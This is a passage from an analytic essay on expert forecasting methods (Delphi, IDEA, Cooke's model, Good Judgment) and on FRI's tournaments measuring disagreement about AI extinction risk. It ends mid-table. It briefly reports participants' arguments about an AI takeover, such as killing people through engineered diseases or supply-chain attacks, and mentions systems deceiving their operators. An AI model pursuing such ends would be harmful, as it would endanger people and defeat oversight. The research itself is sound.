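The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to give experts the benefits of a meeting without its social pressures. Panellists answer a questionnaire privately, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually a mean or median. In the classical version, panellists whose answers are far from the median also give their reasons anonymously. The panellists then answer again, and after two or three rounds the organiser averages their final answers. Because the answers are anonymous, panellists can change their minds without embarrassment and do not know which answer came from the most senior person.

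*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviews studies that compared Delphi panels with averages of independent answers, taken either from separate groups or from the panels' own first rounds. Twelve studies favoured Delphi, two found no substantial difference, and two found it less accurate.

The count overstates the evidence. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported significant improvements, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount that was not statistically significant. The other two found a benefit only under certain conditions. In one, from 1971, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own fields but less accurate on others. In the other, from 1984, panels improved at predicting when an event would happen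 but not whether it would. This is only one study, but if its result applied to AI, Delphi would help more with timelines than with the probability of a catastrophe.

In one of the two studies that found no difference, all the panellists had the same information. Rowe and Wright comment that this left Delphi no basis for improving on the average, which fits the theory that people gain most from an exchange when they know different things.

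Panellists' answers generally converge over the rounds, but this does not show that they become more accurate. *Delphi Critique* describes the outcome as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Rowe and Wright cite two studies from the 1980s in which people who answered again without seeing anyone else's answers did at least as well as those who received feedback. However, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy, whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

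The type of feedback may explain part of this conflict. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's averages, gave others only the group's reasons, and asked a third group to answer again with no feedback. The panellists who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy, and their accuracy improved the most. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. This suggests that reasons are more useful than averages, although the experiment did not vary how much the panellists disagreed.

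Most other Delphi studies provide less evidence about why the method works. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that validation studies are few and often omit relevant details of the procedure. Many used students instead of experts. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured procedures.

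Rowe and Wright recommend ending the rounds when answers become stable, even if the answers are still far apart. They consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. Experts on AI catastrophe may well have such reasons.

### The IDEA protocol

Delphi panellists normally exchange only written answers. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a conversation. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, lists five steps:

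1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The organisers combine these estimates and give the experts feedback.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these into the final answer.

The experts never have to agree. An expert who finds the discussion unconvincing can privately repeat their first estimate. Because each expert answers twice, researchers can compare the average estimate before the discussion with the average after it.

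*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) describes using the protocol to forecast geopolitical events. It reports that the protocol performed well compared with both an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. These are demanding benchmarks, but the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the discussion. Participants may also have improved because they saw the group's estimates or thought about the question a second time. The comparisons also do not show whether a diverse group benefits more from the protocol than a like-minded one.

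Studies of an older method, the nominal group technique, test discussion more directly. Participants make estimates, talk, and then make new estimates in private, so the method differs from Delphi mainly in allowing conversation. Of the six comparisons that Rowe and Wright cite, two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suggest that talking may give too much influence to the most vocal or eloquent members. A facilitator might prevent this, but the older studies give little reason to assume that conversation is better than a written exchange of reasons.

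### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who perform better on test questions, and it requires no exchange between experts. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their judgments. Experts answer the questions of interest and about ten test questions from their own field, known as seed questions (Cooke and Colson 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The analysts know the answers to the seed questions or learn them afterwards.

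Experts typically give three numbers for each quantity. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. Over many questions, the true values should fall in the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the actual shares and *N* for the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

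2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals.

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, so a higher score is better. Experts also receive an information score, which is higher if their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In the following example, Greta gives narrower ranges than Farid, but four of the ten true values fall outside hers.

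| | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Greta | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 27% |

If one more true value fell outside Greta's ranges, her calibration score would drop to 0.014 and her weight to about 5%. The method therefore penalises overconfidence severely, but a single question can greatly change an expert's weight. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score and ignore experts who fall below it.

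*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 applications of expert elicitation from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts had acceptable scores for calibration, or statistical accuracy. Overall, combinations that weighted experts by performance were more accurate and more informative than those that weighted them equally.

A test is too favourable to performance weights if analysts use the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. To avoid this, analysts can use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) responds to several researchers who had attempted cross-validation with a database of studies that Delft University of Technology published in 2008.

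The way analysts divide the questions between setting the weights and testing them can affect the result considerably. Suppose Greta missed five of the ten questions, and an analyst leaves out one of those five and recalculates the weights from the other nine. Her calibration score rises from 0.014 to 0.063 and her weight from about 5% to 18%, but the analyst then tests these weights on the omitted question, which she got wrong. Leaving out one question at a time is therefore biased against performance weighting. Leaving out half of the questions reduces this bias, but five questions are too few to tell a good expert from a lucky one. A disappointing result could mean that past performance is a poor guide, or that the analyst had too little data to set the weights.

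The classical model addresses only how to weight experts' forecasts and does not test whether experts learn from their opponents. It could reduce the influence of overconfident AI experts, perhaps by using seed questions about computing costs or next year's benchmark results. But if worried and sceptical experts did equally well on those questions, the weights would not help settle their dispute. An expert could also forecast computing costs very well but judge poorly whether a future system will deceive its operators.

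### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments, ran randomised experiments on training and teamwork. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people, not counting prediction-market traders, to nine conditions. Participants worked alone, worked alone but saw the distribution of others' forecasts, or joined an online team of up to 25 people. In each of these settings, they received probability training, scenario training or no training.

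Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught participants to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates, and avoid errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training, which was equally long, taught participants to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and make sure the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. In the second year, the researchers dropped scenario training and grouped 60 of the best forecasters into five teams of superforecasters.

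The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the usual formula. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.50.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
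| Year 1: alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1: alone, saw others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Year 1: in a team | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 2: alone | 0.39 | not tested | 0.36 |
| Year 2: in a team | 0.32 | not tested | 0.28 |

Superforecasters scored 0.19 in the same period of the second year. They were chosen for their past performance, so their advantage does not show how teamwork would affect ordinary forecasters.

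Participants chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, both training and teamwork still clearly improved accuracy. Probability training helped significantly more than scenario training, which helped more than no training. Scenario training helped most in the first week of a question, when it lowered the average score by 0.03 for people working alone and 0.06 for those in teams. In the middle weeks it made almost no difference. Thinking through different futures may be most useful before much news is available, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

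Scenario training was the experiment's closest test of outcome trees, but it combined trees with several other lessons and did not require participants to build a tree for every forecast. Even so, the result suggests that forecasters gain more from learning to use past frequencies than from learning to draw more branches. Rowe and Wright likewise considered it an open question whether splitting a probability into conditional parts is worthwhile.

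The people who saw others' forecasts were more accurate than people who worked entirely alone, but less accurate than team members, who could also share news articles, explain their reasoning and criticise one another. Seeing others' forecasts therefore does not seem to explain the whole benefit of teamwork. But teams also received extra instruction in weighing evidence and offering constructive criticism, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of conversation. Team members who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2, although more capable or motivated people may have commented more.

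These scores measure the accuracy of individuals, so they do not show whether teams beat a simple average of forecasts that people made alone.

Training improved calibration in both years. Teamwork improved calibration in the second year, and in both years it helped people distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Some overconfidence remained. When forecasters were certain of an outcome during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

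None of these studies, from Delphi to the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned forecasters to partners with opposing views. Such a trial would first record everyone's forecasts, then randomly give some people a like-minded partner and others one who disagrees with them. Both groups would need the same instructions, time and information. Without this comparison, the benefits of teamwork are only indirect evidence for adversarial collaboration.

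### Bias, information and noise

A later analysis, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), helps to explain how teams improved. It separates forecasting errors into three sources and illustrates them with a game in which people forecast the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The Brier scores in this table follow from that example and use the usual scale of 0 to 1.

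| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% after tails, 60% after heads | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

The second forecaster has useful information. The third has the same information but is biased, because her forecasts are too high on average. The fourth forecaster's numbers vary as much as the second's, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome. In the example, this noise makes him less accurate than someone who knows nothing.

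For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume that a continuous variable Z determines the outcome, and that the event happens if Z is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is another variable, F. They then define

bias = average of F − average of Z,

information = covariance of F and Z,

noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z.

They applied this model to yes-or-no questions from all four years of the tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Bias therefore meant overestimating or underestimating the chance of change, and most groups overestimated it. The table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

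| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

Training was meant to correct biases, but it improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Noise reduction was also the largest benefit of teamwork, the only intervention that clearly reduced bias too. Under the model, the probability that teams were less biased than people working alone was at least 99%, while the probability that superforecasters were less biased than ordinary trained teams was only 73%.

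The reduction in bias is the most encouraging result here for adversarial collaboration, because averaging cannot remove a bias that forecasters share. The organisers had warned teams about groupthink and told them to address arguments against their own views. Satopää and colleagues suggest that this second-guessing may have reduced the bias. This is plausible, but they did not compare these teams with teams given different instructions.

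The noise result is harder to interpret because the model treats everyone in a group as interchangeable. If half the members consistently forecast too high and half consistently forecast too low, the model counts the difference between them as noise. Some of the noise reduction in teams could therefore have come from people with opposing views moving closer together, which simple averaging could also achieve. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, so its measure of bias covers only one part of poor calibration.

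### From geopolitical questions to AI catastrophe

The tournament questions that Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for 102 days on average, and Satopää and colleagues used only those open for at most 180 days. In the latter analysis, teamwork reduced bias more in forecasts made about two months before the outcome than in forecasts made shortly before it. Extending that trend to forecasts made decades ahead would be rash. Team members in the tournament could exchange the latest news as a deadline approached, and they learned their scores after it passed. Experts forecasting the year 2100 will get some relevant news but no final score in time to learn from it.

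The events were also fairly common, with the status quo changing in about a fifth of the cases that Satopää and colleagues analysed. Probability training taught people to look for similar events in the past, but experts disagree about which past events, if any, resemble an AI catastrophe. If a worried expert compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species and a sceptic compares it with earlier technologies, telling them to use past frequencies will not resolve their disagreement.

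Even in ordinary tournaments, surprises can make good forecasting procedures look bad. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. That December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A constant forecast of about 15% would have scored 1.44 and one of 19% would have scored 1.31, so a small difference between two reasonable forecasts produced a clear difference in scores. Averaging scores over many questions reduces the effect of such surprises, but this isn't possible for AI catastrophes because there can't be many of them to average over.

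Competition may also distort forecasts of unlikely events. Satopää and colleagues noticed that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams about ten days before questions closed, as their average forecasts fell below the actual rate of change, possibly because they wanted to win. A forecaster who understates a small probability usually scores slightly better, because the event probably won't happen, and in a tournament about catastrophes she could keep that advantage for decades.

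Finally, all four procedures need known answers to show which forecasts were better. Satopää and colleagues say it is arguably impossible to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event.

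## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which it offered superforecasters and experts on global dangers money to persuade each other. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Bridget Williams and FRI, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Some were about near-term topics such as AI benchmarks and the cost of hydrogen, while others asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100.

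Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams with members of their own group, and later in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. Each team wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. Members kept individual forecasts, which they could revise until the end of the fourth stage. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and gave bonuses for persuasive rationales.

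The format was looser than an adversarial collaboration because participants did not have to restate their opponents' arguments or agree on cruxes in advance. Avital Morris, who wrote with FRI about the tournament's lessons, lists both requirements as features of the stricter projects FRI planned next.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited some of them for their interest in existential risk. Comments under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite the full report's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives unusual attention to such risks. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more worried than their colleagues.

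### Reciprocal scoring

In 2022, FRI could not reward participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 it asked them for both their own probability and a prediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants whose predictions of the others' answers were closest earned the highest reciprocal scores, as Rose Hadshar explains in another post written with FRI.

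The idea goes back to a contest imagined by John Maynard Keynes, in which people win by guessing what the other entrants will choose. If everyone in such a contest expects everyone else to say 1%, they can all score perfectly by saying 1% without studying the question. Karger and colleagues, who set out the method before the tournament, argue that organisers can choose rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. Forecasters then do best by looking for the right answer, because other careful forecasters will be doing the same. In Karger and colleagues' proposal, each team predicted another team's median, but XPT participants predicted the views of experts and superforecasters, including their own group.

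Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known how their colleagues think.

Within each group, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The table compares the median forecasts for AI by 2100.

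| | All superforecasters (88) | Top-scoring fifth (16) | All AI experts (about 30) | Top-scoring fifth (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

These results would favour the sceptics if reciprocal scores measured skill at judging the distant future, but the same pattern would appear without any such skill if people assumed that others think as they do. Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% and guessed that superforecasters agreed would have been almost exactly right, while someone at 10% who made the same assumption would have been too high by a factor of 26. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed article on the tournament, reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it,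 which gives some reason to suspect that this happened.

### The forecasts by kind of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The next table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. The specialists in each row are experts on that danger. The nuclear figures come from FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* and the pathogen figures from Williams.

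| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

FRI reports that the groups disagreed most about AI, which is true in percentage points. But as a ratio, their disagreement about extinction from AI was barely larger than their disagreement about nuclear weapons, and much smaller than that about engineered pathogens. On the logarithmic measure of disagreement that FRI uses for cruxes, AI scores 0.024, engineered pathogens 0.020, and nuclear weapons 0.004. The pathogen figures are the least reliable because only seven specialists answered the final survey.

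For nuclear risk, the specialists' median forecast was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe but more than seven times as high for extinction. FRI suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter (the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause) than about the chance of a nuclear war. Better climate models could in principle reduce the disagreement about nuclear winter.

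The arguments about AI were more varied. Some participants doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Others doubted that it could kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of reaching them. More worried participants replied that an AI system could use many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

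A survey after the tournament was meant to separate the question of timing from that of danger. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates if AGI arrives by 2070. But the survey question, as she quotes it, was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, without assuming AGI. The apparent increase could therefore come entirely from the change in wording.

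Very small probabilities are hard to interpret. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids add up to 0.47%, less than half of their median for all causes. Medians don't have to add up, and there may be other dangers, but the difference is larger than their median for AI. FRI also surveyed members of the public. According to a comment under FRI's announcement, they gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied that the format probably mattered less to the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the difference between the experts and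 the superforecasters.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons and pathogens. They may see the world as more fragile in general. If so, an argument about the design of AI systems would address only part of their disagreement with people who gave lower estimates.

The two groups sometimes agreed on priorities even when their probabilities differed. FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. In the final survey, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second for the $50 billion budget.

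### How little the groups moved

Morris writes that on the questions where participants had disagreed most, such as extinction from AI by 2100, they disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning. The organisers had expected discussion to bring forecasts closer together. Participants wrote more than five million words of reasoning and debate, but even the most active seldom changed their minds. Karger and colleagues conclude in the 2025 article that neither side materially changed the other's views.

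Forecasts shifted most clearly on questions that participants had not debated. FRI kept questions about catastrophe or extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions because detailed arguments might have given dangerous people ideas. Participants answered those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Change in superforecasters' median | Change in specialists' median |
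|---|---|---|
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | Fell about tenfold | Fell about tenfold |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | Fell about tenfold | Rose slightly |
| Catastrophe from either kind | Same order of magnitude | Same order of magnitude |

The gap on engineered pathogens therefore grew from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold. The teams debated a related question, whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, and this may have contributed. But the number of specialists who answered also fell from 14 to 7, so some of the change in their median could be due to who responded.

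Karger and colleagues consider why months of debate had so little effect. Perfectly rational forecasters patiently sifting the evidence should have influenced each other more. The small effect is less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

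But that pattern has a more innocent explanation. Anyone who expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The proponents' overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain this way. They also mean that the agreement theorems did not apply, since those theorems assume that each person knows the other's probability. Some participants blamed the slow written exchanges for the lack of persuasion, a complaint that FRI's 2023 project tested.

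### Accuracy on 38 near-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September, summarises the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

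Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
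| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid progress in language models drove all four, so they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, favouring the experts' forecasts by less than 4 to 1. The results also concern the speed of AI progress and do not test anyone's view of what advanced AI would do.

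Experts' forecasts were less accurate than superforecasters' on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected faster technical progress than superforecasters on AI, where their forecasts were more accurate. Their greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field.

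The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain more than five times the spread in accuracy between the groups. Weak evidence suggests that the median also beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Individual forecasters did not beat either baseline. FRI says the baselines were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

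### Near-term accuracy and views on extinction

FRI then tested whether participants' near-term accuracy correlated with their forecasts of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Relying on the most accurate forecasters therefore would not clearly settle the dispute.

A weak relationship could still exist, because even with all 169 participants a correlation would have to be about 0.15 or more to be statistically significant, and scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. But a relationship that weak would be a poor reason to dismiss either side. The result also counts against using reciprocal scores to favour the sceptics. People who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk, but people who predicted real events well did not show the same tendency.

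The AI results are a reason to give the experts' views on timelines somewhat more weight than the superforecasters'. They are a much weaker reason to accept the experts' 3% for extinction, because someone can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about its dangers. Both groups may also be wrong about extinction in the same direction. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, warned in an interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

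The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a longer test, but many may not show which side is more accurate. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-run events while disagreeing strongly about the risks those events were meant to predict. They did disagree about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, since both groups expect it.

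### The missing comparison group

The tournament had no comparison group that spent the same four months forecasting without trying to persuade each other, so its results cannot show how much persuasion changed people's forecasts, even though the final gap between the groups was almost as wide as the first. If the discussions drew the groups together while news during those months pushed them apart by the same amount, the gap between their medians would stay the same and the discussions would appear to have had no effect.

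The accuracy scores have the same limitation. Participants may have beaten the public because they were more skilled, tried harder or learned from each other. Comparing their median first and last forecasts would show whether the crowd improved, but the last forecasts also benefited from four more months of news.

If FRI had randomly assigned some participants to mixed teams and others to like-minded ones, researchers could have used the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 to test whether working with people who disagreed improved near-term forecasts. They still couldn't have scored views on extinction against an outcome, but they could have measured how much the mixed teams changed those views.

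## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After FRI published the tournament's results, several readers said that the participants had not argued enough to change each other's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, well-informed people who spent longer on this one subject should come closer to agreement.

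In April and May 2023, FRI had already run a project that could test this, bringing together 22 people to discuss whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. FRI published its full report in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

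The report considers four explanations for the disagreement: too little engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in outlook that go beyond AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

All eleven sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and their reasoning had impressed FRI or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

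FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the remaining debate took place on an online forum.

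The project was a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case would persuade the concerned participants. The concerned participants had no comparable reading list and spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics did.

The table shows each group's forecasts for the ultimate question.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
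|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The reasons participants gave suggest that events outside the project, more than persuasion, lowered the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 20%. Six members of the group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had found that early humans' record of driving other human species extinct was less bleak than expected. A fifth said that the forum discussions and forecasting exercises had drawn attention to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, and the sixth gave no reason. If the three who cited the response to AI had kept their original forecasts, the group's median would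 still have been 25%.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Some made changes after simply rereading the question. One sceptic raised a forecast after noticing that a collapse this century would count even if extinction followed only after 2100, but later lowered it after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of humanity. Another had said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their forecast should already reflect that chance, and raised it tenfold.

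FRI had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so even these small changes do not measure the effect of the debate. It also chose participants because they disagreed, and did not look for people with forecasts between 1% and 10%, who might have been easier to persuade or better at explaining each side to the other. The gap between the medians is therefore weak evidence of how far apart experts are in general.

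### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that their opponents were worried about rapid progress in AI, the unsolved technical problem of controlling it, and commercial incentives to be careless.

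However, each group's summary of the other's case left out something important. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post pointed out that the concerned group's own list opened with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' summary omits. The concerned group's summary omits two of the sceptics' main points: that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous, and that there is little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. Both points turned out to be central to the dispute.

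FRI's researchers compared the lists and did not ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them. In a stricter test, each side would have graded summaries of its own case without knowing who wrote them. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some complained that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or the facts.

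The report calls this "moderate evidence" against the engagement objection in its summary and "strong evidence" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems the better description. Superforecasters who spend 80 hours on the subject have encountered the arguments, so Alexander's explanation can't account for most of the gap that remained. But people may need years to absorb an unfamiliar view, or they might have learned more from different opponents.

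### Why each side had its own cruxes

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events before 2030 should narrow their disagreement. Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their risk forecast if the answer was "yes". FRI used these to calculate their forecast if the answer was "no".

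The table shows some of the most important cruxes. Each figure is a separate group median, so a row does not describe any one person.

| Crux, by 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk after "yes" / "no" | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
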